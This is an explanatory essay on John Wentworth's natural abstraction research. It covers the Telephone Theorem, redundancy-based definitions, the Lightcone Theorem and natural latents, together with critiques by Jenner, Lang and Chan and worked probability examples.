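# Joint distributions over low-level variables as the starting point of natural abstraction research

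## The world as a large collection of random variables

Natural abstraction research uses probability to try to explain how minds manage with few concepts in a very detailed world. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, began it around 2020. It is part of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents, goals and models of the world are. An abstraction here is a short summary, such as "tree" or the speed of a wheel, that keeps only the useful information about something complicated. Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world favours some abstractions over others, and that a calculation could in principle find them. To set up that calculation, he describes the world as a very large set of random variables with one joint probability distribution.

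### The gear

Wentworth's usual example is a metal gear turning in a gearbox. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), he picks out patches of the gear about a nanometre across, each with a hundred or so atoms, and assigns one random variable to each patch. X1 gives the approximate position and velocity of every atom in patch 1, X2 does the same for patch 2, and so on. Position and velocity each take three numbers per atom, so a single patch needs about 600 numbers. Together, these low-level variables give the detailed state of the gear.

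As Wentworth explains in *Anatomy of a Gear*, the vibrations of one atom in a gear correlate with those of the atoms next to it, but the correlation fades over a short distance. Knowing the motion of every atom in one patch would therefore tell us almost nothing about atoms on the far side of the gear, beyond what we could learn from the patch's average motion. That average gives an estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, and the rotation speed in turn gives the average motion of every other patch. It also helps predict the motion of neighbouring gears. For predictions about distant atoms, this single number can replace the 3n numbers that make up the velocities of n atoms. Predicting the sound of the gear when a hammer hits it, however, still requires the vibrations.

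The patches probably have to be bigger than a nanometre for the example to work. At room temperature, thermal motion moves an iron atom at roughly 200 metres per second along any one direction, so the average velocity of a hundred atoms still fluctuates by about 20 metres per second, which is more than the rim speed of most everyday gears. A patch a fifth of a micrometre across holds several hundred million atoms, which reduces the fluctuation to about a centimetre per second. The example therefore works with larger patches, but someone has to choose their size, and that choice affects how much anyone can learn from one patch.

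### Probability and information

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on the state of the system, such as which side a coin lands on. Formally, it is a function of that state. For example, one random variable takes the complete state of the gear and returns the part that describes patch 7.

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of all the variables. Wentworth's smallest case has two variables, a fair coin and a written record of how it landed. If the writer makes a mistake one time in ten, the joint distribution is this:

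| | Record reads "H" | Record reads "T" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Coin shows tails | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The table for the gear would have one dimension per patch and an enormous number of cells, but it would be the same kind of object.

Two variables X and Y are independent when knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other, that is, when P(x, y) = P(x)P(y) for all values. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when the same holds once Z is fixed, so that P(x, y | z) = P(x | z)P(y | z). If two clerks record the same fair coin toss without conferring, and each has a one-in-ten error rate, both write "H" 41 per cent of the time, whereas independence would give 25 per cent. Once we know how the coin landed, one clerk's record no longer helps in guessing the other's. In the gear, the rotation speed corresponds to the coin toss, and two distant patches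 correspond to the clerks' records.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits: H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). A fair coin has one bit of entropy and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. A perfect record shares one bit with the coin. With the one-in-ten error rate, a record shares only about 0.53 bits with the coin, and the two clerks' records share about 0.32 bits with each other. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and its conditional version, I(X; Y | Z), is zero exactly when they are independent given Z.

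Nobody could write down the full table for a gear. Even if each patch had only two possible states, 300 patches would have about 10⁹⁰ joint states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. What rescues the situation is that each patch interacts directly only with the metal touching it. A Bayes net exploits this. It is a graph with one node per variable and arrows for direct influence, and it lets one write the joint distribution as a product in which each variable depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it:

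P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of X1) × ... × P(xn | parents of Xn)

If the 300 two-state patches formed a single chain, 599 numbers would be enough to specify their joint distribution. A coin, its record and a photocopy of the record form the simplest such chain, with an arrow from each to the next. Wentworth also allows the gear to be modeled as a Markov random field, which has no arrows and uses an edge to join any two chunks of metal that touch.

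A Markov blanket is a set of variables such that, given their values, the variables on one side of the set are independent of those on the other. The written record is a blanket between the coin and the photocopy, because someone who has read the record learns nothing more about the photocopy by looking at the coin. In the gear, a complete ring of metal between the hub and the rim is also a blanket, because the hub can influence the rim only through the ring.

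### What the probabilities stand for

At any moment, a gear has one actual state. If physics is deterministic, earlier states determined that one, and it isn't obvious what a probability over the arrangements of the gear's atoms could mean. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, raised this problem repeatedly in a 2022 interview with Wentworth, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

Wentworth's answer begins with measurement. Someone measuring a billiard ball's position with a ruler can't detect a difference of a nanometre. Each collision then roughly doubles the error in a ball's angle. This growth is exponential (27 doublings turn a nanometre into more than ten centimetres), so the observer soon has no idea where the balls are. The probabilities describe the observer's ignorance, and the balls themselves can still be fully deterministic.

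Filan objected that in many-worlds quantum mechanics, the evolution of the world never destroys information, because two different initial states always lead to two different later states. Wentworth accepted this but said that information is lost in observation. The function from the system's state to the observer's observations sends many states to the same observation, even when the function from present state to future state doesn't. Filan replied that the observer is a physical system too, and asked why, if chaos makes the balls so sensitive to each other's exact positions, the observer isn't equally sensitive to them.

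Wentworth gave two answers. The first was empirical: Filan could guess the positions of the balls, somebody else could measure them to the nanometre, and the comparison would show that the mutual information between Filan and the balls is small. The second was a counting argument. An observer has vastly fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, so the observer's state can't encode everything else unless everything else has an extremely simple structure. Filan wondered whether it might, given that the universe began in a low-entropy state. Wentworth said he didn't know of any such thing. A low-entropy beginning is a standard idea in cosmology, so the question deserved a better reply. The counting argument probably still holds, because a low-entropy beginning leaves an enormous number of exact states open, and an observer made of a few of the atoms can't tell which of them was the real one.

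So the probabilities express what an observer with limited access to the world doesn't know, but this doesn't specify which observer. In a comment under *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth described his models as "God's eye" models. He calculates the abstractions from outside the model and expects an agent inside it to be able to measure little besides those abstractions. But an observer who saw everything in a deterministic world would not need probabilities, so even the God's-eye distribution must represent some observer's incomplete knowledge.

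### How the definitions developed

The picture of the world as a large collection of random variables has stayed much the same since 2020, but the definition of an abstraction has changed several times. In the early posts, an abstraction was a summary good enough to answer some class of queries about a system. A gearbox's rotation speed, for example, is enough to answer queries about how it will move but not about how it will sound. Which summaries count as abstractions therefore depends on the queries, and Wentworth came to focus on one very broad class, questions about things far away.

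An abstraction was then defined as information at a distance, meaning the information a part of the system carries about parts separated from it by many layers of other variables. The main result for this definition is the 2021 Telephone Theorem, which describes what information survives passing through many layers. In 2022 Wentworth switched to a definition based on redundancy, in which an abstraction is information that can be recovered from many different variables, so it remains available if any one of them is lost. He hoped this definition would yield the same abstractions without first having to specify what counts as far away.

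Natural latents followed in 2023. A latent is a variable added to a model to explain how the given variables depend on one another, as the rotation speed explains why distant patches move together. *Natural Latents: The Math* combines two conditions on a latent, roughly that the given variables are independent once the latent is fixed and that each of them gives the same information about it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, applied these conditions to two Bayesian agents, which reason by updating probabilities. The agents agree in their predictions about everything they observe but may explain it with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that under these conditions one agent's latents are a function of the other's, and that no more general conditions guarantee this without further constraints.

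Experiments came much more slowly. In 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test his ideas, but *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) reports that there had still been no major empirical test by March 2023. Its appendix describes two attempts that Wentworth had mentioned but not written up. One, on the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules), basically failed. The other, on a neural network that generates images, went well by his account.

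### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Jenner and colleagues distinguish two claims that both go by the name "natural abstraction." The Universality Hypothesis is that many different cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that one can describe those abstractions mathematically as functions of redundant or conserved information.

Minds might converge on the same concepts for a reason the mathematics doesn't capture, such as a shared evolutionary history. The mathematics might also pick out a definite set of summaries that almost no minds use.

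The case for convergence rests mostly on examples. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pointed to babies, who learn the word "apple" from one or two demonstrations. There are so many ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that, by his estimate, learning the right one by brute force would take something like 2 to the power of a million examples. So babies must already have strong expectations about which groupings deserve a word, and natural abstractions would explain why they expect those groupings. This is a good argument that humans have some such bias, but weaker evidence that other kinds of mind share it, since all babies have much the same brain. At the time of their paper, Jenner and colleagues found the evidence from neural networks mixed, with some features recurring across networks and others appearing in only one training run. They also noted that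 no theorem yet implied any form of universality. The existing theorems concern the second claim. They start from variables and a distribution, and derive what is redundant or what survives at a distance.

### What the picture takes as given

Before any of these definitions can produce an abstraction, somebody has to supply:

1. a space of possible states of the system, such as all the arrangements and motions of the gear's atoms;
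2. a probability for each state, or for each range of states where they vary continuously;
3. a variable choice, meaning a way of splitting the total state into separate variables X1, ..., Xn, such as one per patch;
4. for information at a distance, also a graph of neighbours or some other set of Markov blankets, so that "far away" has a meaning. Redundancy and natural latents can do without this.

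The dispute is about the choice of variables. Wentworth remarked in the slides for a talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, hosted by the Topos Institute, that empirically "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". Jenner and colleagues object that picking the chunks differently can change which information is redundant, even when the states and their probabilities stay the same.

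## Abstraction as information that survives at a distance

Information at a distance assumes more than Wentworth's later definitions, but it offers a simple reason to expect different minds to keep the same information. Most of what a creature cares about is some distance away, and noise destroys most details before they can travel that far. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. Each of the cat's hairs disturbs the air slightly as it moves, but other disturbances swamp the effect before the mouse could use it to predict anything. The cat's position and direction of movement have longer-lasting effects. A bird watching from a roof, or a person trying to photograph the cat, would end up with much the same information as the mouse, although they want different things.

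A function f summarizes a part X of the system well enough when P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far away from X. Someone who knows only f(X) can predict the distant variables as well as someone who knows X. If X is one patch of the gear, f(X) is the gear's rotation speed.

### The Telephone Theorem

In the children's game of telephone, people in a line whisper a message from one to the next, and it usually comes out garbled at the far end. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) models the whole world on this game. Suppose someone measures a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The toaster's temperature is the original message, M0. The nearest layer of air is M1, the next is M2, and so on out to the thermometer. Physics is local, so the toaster can affect the thermometer only through the layers in between. Each layer is therefore a Markov blanket that encloses all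 the earlier ones. Together they form a Markov chain, M0 → M1 → M2 → ..., in which each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it.

Someone who mishears a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, so information that seemed lost can come back. The definition of a blanket already allows for this, because a layer has to block every path from the original message to whatever lies beyond the layer. If the speaker still remembers the message and might repeat it next week, the speaker's memory is part of this week's layer. Likewise, a book that records the message is part of every layer in the meantime, even if nobody opens it for a century.

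Lawrence Chan, one of the authors of the paper by Jenner and colleagues, wrote out a formal version of the theorem. For any such chain of discrete or continuous variables, there is a function fn for each layer such that:

1. fn(Mn) is all anyone needs from layer n to predict M0, so P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | fn(Mn));
2. as n grows, fn(Mn) converges to a limit.

The proof starts by counting the information that two neighbouring layers jointly carry about M0. There are two ways to do the count, depending on which layer comes first:

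I(M0; Mn) + I(M0; Mn+1 | Mn) = I(M0; Mn+1) + I(M0; Mn | Mn+1)

The second term on the left is zero, because layer n+1 gets all its information about M0 from layer n. Rearranging the rest gives:

I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mn+1) = I(M0; Mn | Mn+1)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the information about M0 never increases from one layer to the next. This is the data processing inequality. The information also can't fall below zero, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit, and the drops between layers must shrink towards zero. Each drop is exactly the information about M0 that layer n has and layer n+1 lacks. Far enough out, neighbouring layers must therefore give almost the same prediction, P(M0 | Mn) ≈ P(M0 | Mn+1). If we take fn(Mn) to be the distribution P(M0 | Mn), both parts of the theorem follow, apart from some careful work with limits.

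### A chain of noisy copies

As a test case, let M0 be a fair coin toss, and let each later bit copy the one before it with a 10 per cent chance of error. An even number of errors cancels out, so the bit after n copies matches the coin with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Links | Chance of matching the coin | Information about the coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 |
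| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 |

In the later rows, each extra link destroys about 36 per cent of the remaining information. More careful copying only delays the loss. With a 1 per cent error rate, the chain can be about eleven times as long before it loses the same amount, but after 100 links only 0.013 bits are left. With perfect copying, the full bit survives any number of links.

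The limit in the theorem is zero for any fixed error rate strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. The upper bound is excluded because a copyist who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. Wentworth's main conclusion is that information disappears over long distances unless nearly all the layers conserve it nearly perfectly.

### Deterministic constraints

In statistics, fn is called a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is any function of the data. It is sufficient for predicting M0 if, once it is known, the rest of the data does not improve the prediction. It is minimal if it discards as much as possible while remaining sufficient, which means it treats two states of a layer as the same whenever they lead to the same prediction about M0.

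For example, suppose three clerks independently record one coin toss, each with a one-in-ten error rate. Their records can form eight possible sets, but only the number of "H"s matters for inferring the toss. Two "H"s and one "T" mean a 90 per cent chance of heads, whichever clerk wrote the "T". The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the count, which has four possible values.

Suppose two neighbouring layers carry exactly the same information about M0. They must then give the same prediction of M0 in every pair of states that can occur together, so fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1) with probability 1. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In the game of telephone, the length of the message survives perfectly only if each player always passes on a message as long as the one they heard. Conversely, if two layers always agree on some quantity, and predictions of M0 from either layer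 depend only on that quantity, no information about M0 is lost between them. Since the loss per layer must approach zero in a long chain, Wentworth concludes that only deterministic constraints can carry information indefinitely.

His best example is a sealed box of gas. The layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, so "far away" means far in the future. Collisions scramble nearly all the information about the molecules' starting positions and velocities, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Physicists already describe gases with these quantities, or equivalently with temperature, density and pressure, so the definition picks out an abstraction that people found useful long before the theorem.

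However, the example depends on some real randomness. Under laws that never destroy information, like those in Filan's objection, the minimal summary would be the entire state of the gas. Wentworth avoids this by appealing to quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies. Rounding each snapshot to what an instrument can measure would also lose information, but rounded snapshots generally don't form a Markov chain, because the discarded digits still affect what happens later. Without quantum randomness, the theorem would need a more careful account of what the observer doesn't know.

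The constraints don't have to hold exactly at any layer. Wentworth illustrates this by imagining cutting two new pieces of string to match an old one, throwing the old one away, and repeating this with each new piece. Suppose each cut has a typical random error of one millimetre. No piece exactly matches the piece it came from, but the average length of each generation is very stable. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, and the typical error of their average is √(1 − 1/2ⁿ) millimetres, which never exceeds one millimetre. Between the tenth and eleventh generations, the average typically moves by only about 0.02 millimetres. With only one copy per generation, the typical error would reach ten millimetres after 100 rounds and keep growing.

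The string example doesn't fit Wentworth's claim, in a later summary of his project, that information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run." The first cuts made it impossible to recover the original length exactly, but generations later someone could still estimate it to within about a millimetre. Jenner and colleagues point out in their appendix that the probability of two successive layers agreeing exactly can be zero at every step, and they worry that people who know the theorem only from summaries will miss this.

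### How much the theorem proves

Leon Lang, who also co-wrote that paper, had earlier commented on *The Telephone Theorem* with what he called an "uncharitable summary." He found the mathematics "pretty tautological," although he didn't think the proof was trivial. On his reading, the theorem has two parts. First, keeping the distribution P(M0 | Mn) is enough to predict M0 from Mn, which is true almost by definition. Second, these distributions eventually stop changing much, because information loss can't continue forever.

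This is a fair description of the mathematics, and the convergence follows from a textbook result in probability, Lévy's downward theorem. But Wentworth mainly wanted the theorem as a guide for computation. To calculate directly how one part of a chair affects a distant part, a program would have to sum over all the possible states of the wood in between, which is infeasible for all but very small systems. Searching for quantities that neighbouring layers share only requires solving equations, which is hard but much more manageable. Jenner and colleagues doubt that the theorem helps as much as he hoped.

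One reason for doubt is that the theorem doesn't provide any recognizable quantities. The function fn is a list of probabilities for M0, and the proof doesn't turn that list into something like a temperature. Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted to replace the probabilities with averages, pressures and volumes, and said he had no idea how to find such quantities in general.

Lang also noticed that the theorem seems to run in the wrong direction. It keeps M0 fixed and moves the other layer farther away, so fn summarizes the distant air for someone who wants to know about the toaster. An abstraction of the toaster should summarize the toaster for people who want to predict many distant things. In Lang's terms, the theorem varies the sender of the information but not the receiver. It therefore doesn't show whether we can discard any details of a nearby object when predicting what happens in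 many different places.

Everything beyond layer n gets its information about the toaster through layer n. So if we know the distribution over layer n given the toaster's state, P(Mn | M0), we can predict everything further out as well as if we knew the toaster's full state. This distribution, viewed as a function of M0, is therefore a single summary of the toaster that works for every receiver beyond layer n.

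But it may never allow a less detailed summary either. In the chain with 10 per cent error, heads and tails lead to slightly different predictions at every distance. An exact summary must therefore keep the whole coin toss, even after ten links, where it provides less than a hundredth of a bit of information. To discard anything, we have to tolerate small errors in prediction, and the theorem doesn't set a limit on their size.

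### From conserved to low-dimensional

An abstraction has to consist of relatively few numbers to be useful to a small brain. Wentworth sometimes cited the Telephone Theorem as a reason to expect this. He once described it as "basically proven" that, in most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system captures the information relevant far away. He added that he hadn't yet dealt with the summary's dimension. Jenner and colleagues replied that the dimension was the whole point of the claim.

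The theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. If every layer copies the previous one perfectly, the chain satisfies the theorem and the final summary is as large as the original message. Starlight comes close to this. The light in our photographs of the Andromeda galaxy left it about 2.5 million years ago, and the largest photographs have more than a billion pixels. A billion numbers is almost nothing compared with the number of atoms in a galaxy, so the example fits Wentworth's claim about relative size. It doesn't support the stronger idea that only a handful of numbers survive over a long distance.

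Wentworth later conceded that he had been overexcited. He had relied on intuitions from physics and treated deterministic constraints as if they implied few dimensions in practice, which he came to think was arguably false in general. The case for small summaries therefore rests on examples such as the gas and on simulations that measure correlations between distant parts of a system, like the one in his Topos Institute slides.

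### Useful abstractions at finite distances

The theorem describes the limit of an infinitely long chain, but people use abstractions at ordinary distances. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with the gear's rotation speed, which matters to someone standing a few feet away. Noise wipes it out before it reaches an observer in another galaxy, and by the heat death of the universe nothing about the gear will matter. If an abstraction had to survive to infinity, the gear's rotation speed wouldn't count as one.

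The limit can miss information that survives over long but finite distances. Suppose a message consists of two independent bits, and each link copies the first with a 10 per cent chance of error and the second with a one-in-a-million chance. About 1.53 of the original two bits survive after one link, 1.01 after ten, and 0.99 after a thousand, when nearly all the remaining information is about the second bit. After a million links only 0.013 bits remain, and the limit is zero. The limit therefore doesn't show that someone between ten and a thousand links away is better off remembering the second bit and forgetting the first.

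In their appendix, Jenner and colleagues suggest looking for plateaus of this kind, where the amount of surviving information stays nearly constant over a range of distances. This definition would suit the gear better, but plateaus need not exist. If a message had many bits with error rates spread evenly from one in ten to one in a billion, information would be lost gradually and no distance would be a natural cutoff. Jenner and colleagues raise the open question of whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or levels that blend into one another.

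The proof does limit how many links in a finite chain can lose much information. The total loss can't exceed the amount of information at the start, so a one-bit message can pass through at most 100 links that each lose more than a hundredth of a bit. But a small loss at a link isn't enough to identify an abstraction, because the loss is also small when little information is left.

Wentworth accepted the criticism in full and replied that finite distances had been a major focus of his work for the previous couple of months. He said his earlier proofs were informal partly because he expected the right theory to use finite approximations, didn't yet know the best way to handle them, and saw little point in polishing the infinite version.

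### Which way is far?

The theorem applies to any sequence of nested blankets, and Wentworth counts this freedom as one of its strengths. But the freedom is awkward for a definition of abstraction, because different sequences can lead to different conclusions about the same object.

Suppose someone whispers a colour and a shape to two lines of people, one running north and the other east. Everyone in the northern line repeats the colour perfectly but gets the shape wrong one time in ten. In the eastern line it's the other way round. A chain of blankets running north preserves only the colour, and a chain running east preserves only the shape. If each blanket contains one person from each line, both survive. All three chains are legitimate, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. Real objects also influence their surroundings by several routes, as the gear does through its rotation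 and its sound.

The spacing of the blankets matters less, at least in the limit. If we keep only every tenth layer of air around the toaster, the sequence still converges to the same result. At finite distances spacing does matter, because "ten layers away" is further when the layers are thick. Fixing the theorem's problem with infinity therefore means also having to choose the spacing.

Wentworth's more general formulation, in the Topos Institute slides, also requires this choice, because someone has to specify which other variables count as near each variable. His later definition, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, involves repeatedly redrawing variables at random given the values of the others. This removes the need to choose blankets, but someone still has to choose the variables.

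## Abstraction as information encoded redundantly

Wentworth's redundancy-based definition needs only a list of variables and their joint distribution. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* illustrates it with pencils. Someone can learn that most pencils are wood around a graphite core from any of a great many pencils, and can then predict what the others are made of. The gear's rotation speed is redundant in the same way.

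### Redrawing one variable at a time

To make this precise, Wentworth asks what we could still work out after losing one of the variables. Suppose we have the genomes of many people and delete one. The remaining genomes are all the same at most positions, so we could fill in those parts of the missing genome correctly. People differ at a few positions. If 10 per cent of the remaining genomes have a particular mutation, our replacement should have it with about 10 per cent probability, whether or not the deleted genome did.

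Resampling repeats this many times:

1. Draw a starting value for every variable from the joint distribution, and call the whole collection X⁰.
2. Pick one variable at random and delete its value.
3. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a long time, and call the result X∞.
5. Ask how much information X∞ still contains about X⁰.

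Whatever survives is the redundant information. Statisticians use the same procedure, Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions.

The coin and its written record are the smallest example. If the record is always right and reads "H", then when we redraw the coin from the record, it must show heads. If we then redraw the record from the coin, it must read "H" again. Each variable stores the information while we replace the other, so the full bit survives indefinitely.

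If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw is a noisy copy of the variable we kept, so the information fades as it did in the chain of noisy copies. After 100 redraws of each variable, less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit is left.

Resampling also eventually erases all information about the starting values in any finite system in which every combination of values is possible. Wentworth replies that this can take an extremely long time in large models, often exponential in the number of variables, so he works with infinitely many. How much information survives then depends on whether the number of rounds or the number of variables goes to infinity first. His example is a stick of unknown length and n measurements of it. If each measurement has a typical error of one millimetre, a round that redraws the length and then all the measurements moves their average by about √(2/n)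 millimetres. With a million measurements, the average takes about 500,000 rounds to drift by a millimetre. All the information disappears if the number of rounds goes to infinity first, but the average never moves if the number of measurements does. Wentworth left such subtleties for a mathematician to sort out later.

A commenter on the post raised two further problems. With infinitely many variables, the surviving information might be infinite, so nothing guarantees a small summary. It was also unclear what resampling a patch of metal would mean physically. The commenter's best guess was that an observer forgets one measurement and predicts it from the rest. The result would then depend on what the observer expects, which would undermine the hope that the abstractions are natural.

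Resampling also doesn't quite match the idea of information available in many places. For a finite list of discrete variables, it preserves exactly the information we can still compute from the list whichever one variable we delete, which isn't the same as the information we can read off each variable alone. Suppose we flip two fair coins and a third variable records whether they match. Any two of the three variables determine the other one, so every redraw restores the original value and both bits survive forever. Yet no single variable reveals anything about either of the others. This is a simple case of deterministic computation, which Wentworth mentions as one of the loopholes he still had to close.

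### One summary for every direction

Resampling doesn't use a graph, but the post's two theorems reintroduce one to connect redundancy with distance. By the first theorem, a joint distribution that factors over a graph, as the gear's does over touching chunks of metal, still factors over that graph once we fix everything that resampling conserves. In the gear, this means that after we account for the rotation, each chunk's remaining vibrations still interact directly only with adjacent chunks.

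The second theorem applies to any sequence of nested, non-overlapping blankets. Given the conserved information, the mutual information between the first blanket and the nth goes to zero as n grows. Informally, only deterministic constraints can carry information through infinitely many layers, and resampling can't change a quantity that every layer determines, because the other layers still fix its value while we redraw one of them. The same summary therefore works in every direction. In the example of the two lines of people, resampling conserves both the colour and the shape.

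The first theorem, however, is in doubt. Wentworth reportedly later told reviewers of his work that the proof sketch is incorrect and that the theorem may be false. One gap is in the sketch's use of the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which uses facts about which variables screen off others to write a distribution as a product over a graph. The standard version requires every combination of values to have positive probability, but conserved quantities make some combinations impossible, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply. The second theorem is also in doubt because its proof depends on the first.

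In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth replaced this argument with one that doesn't need infinite limits. It again starts a sampler at X⁰, drawn from the joint distribution. Each step resamples a set of nonadjacent variables given the values of their neighbours. After T steps, the result, X, has the same distribution as X⁰. The theorem is that any parts of X at least 2T links apart are exactly independent given X⁰.

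This holds because a random draw can influence only adjacent variables at the next step. After T steps, only draws fewer than T links away can have affected a region. Two regions 2T links apart therefore have no draws in common, so they are independent given X⁰. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything it could have influenced without going faster than light. The exact result surprised Wentworth, who a year earlier would have expected only an approximation for large T.

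This theorem fixes the Telephone Theorem's problem with finite distances but not its problem with size. X⁰ has as many variables as X, so it isn't a summary. When T is small, X⁰ still resembles X in most of its details. When T is large, most of those details no longer matter, but the theorem guarantees independence only between regions that are very far apart. To get an abstraction, we would have to discard the parts of X⁰ that carry no information about X, and the theorem doesn't limit how much would remain. Like the Telephone Theorem, it also requires a graph.

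### Natural latents

Natural latents need neither a graph nor a sampler. Wentworth and Lorell start from the joint distribution of the observables X1, ..., Xn and ask whether we can add a latent, Λ, that meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X1, ..., Xn are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy.** Each Xi determines Λ by itself, so there are functions with Λ = f1(X1) = ... = fn(Xn).

A latent that meets the first condition is a mediator, and one that meets the second is a "redund". If we roll a die of unknown bias many times, the bias is a mediator, because the rolls are independent once we know it. The colour of a bicycle frame is a redund over small patches of a photograph of the frame, because any patch shows it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately both, because each sizeable chunk of gas reveals it and distant chunks are nearly independent once we know it.

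The approximate version measures both errors in bits. For redundancy, it requires H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for every i, where H(Λ | Xi) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know Xi. For mediation, it requires the true distribution to be within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from one in which the observables are independent given Λ. With two observables, this is equivalent to I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε.

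The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redund. Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Λ allows just one value of Λ′.

The approximate version for two observables is:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

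Mediation and redundancy errors simply add up, so small errors in the conditions lead to a small error in the conclusion.

For an exact example, suppose two clerks record a coin toss without mistakes, and each also notes the result of a private die roll. The toss is a natural latent because it is both a mediator and a redund. The first clerk's complete notes are also a mediator, but they include an irrelevant die roll, while a constant is a redund that contains no information. Wentworth and Lorell call the toss a minimal latent because every mediator determines it. It is also a maximal redund because it determines every redund. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they contain the same information under different labels.

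### Translating between two agents

This uniqueness lets Wentworth and Lorell compare two minds. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X1 and X2. Each agent's latent must account for all the dependence between X1 and X2, so both latents are mediators. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

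If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund, and Bob's mediator must determine it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any mediator Bob might choose. Bob may choose X1 itself, since X1 is trivially independent of X2 once we know X1. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could also choose X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too, which is the redundancy condition.

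The converse is therefore easy to prove, but it lets Bob choose from a very wide range of latents. Suppose two clerks each record a toss with a one-in-ten error rate, and Alice explains their agreement by the toss. Neither record determines the toss, so she has no guarantee that Bob's explanation will include it. He might believe that there was no toss and that the second clerk copied the first one's notes badly. In practice, he would quite likely have thought of the toss too. If we could rule out some of Bob's stranger options, for example by requiring his latent to treat the two clerks alike, Alice might not need full redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this when they describe their conditions as the most general ones "absent further constraints."

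They suggest that the guarantee lets two people name natural latents and be confident that each can in principle express the other's meaning. It would also let a scientist who works with natural latents expect a later theory to contain them, as general relativity contains Newtonian gravity as a limit, provided the old theory's predictions were right and the new one explains the same dependence.

The theorem doesn't show that minds will use natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that they will. A mind that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel has a reason to prefer the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track redundant information. Both pressures lead to the natural latent when one exists.

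### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a biased coin, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches of flips are the observables. The coin's bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is nearly a redund, because the second batch usually has the same median.

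Summing over all the possible pairs of head counts, about a million, gives a redundancy error of about 0.058 bits. This is the average uncertainty about the first median for someone who sees only the second batch. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6 per cent of the possible biases, and within it the median has about one bit of entropy, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

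The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so we need to count the redundancy error only once, which halves the bound to about 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.041 bits.

For discrete variables, a small conditional entropy also means a small chance of error, because the best guess of one variable from the other is wrong with a probability of at most half that entropy in bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low entropy may not imply that some function of one variable equals the other with high probability, but this limit shows that it does when the variables are discrete. Here the limit is 2.9 per cent, and the two medians differ about 1.8 per cent of the time.

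The example illustrates the theorem well, but neither of its latents is a good natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. If the first batch has 900 heads and 100 tails, we expect a similar split in the second, and "mostly heads" doesn't capture this. The exact bias accounts for all the shared information, but no finite batch can determine its infinitely many decimal places. Rounding the bias to a few values is a compromise. Finer rounding accounts for more of the shared information, but it also makes the two batches more likely to fall on different sides of a boundary.

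### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent between X1 and X2 requires a deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and X1 and X2 must be independent given the shared value of f1(X1) and f2(X2). This means we can reorder the rows and columns of the joint probability table so that all the non-zero entries fall into separate blocks, with X1 and X2 independent inside each block. The value of the natural latent identifies the block that contains the pair (X1, X2).

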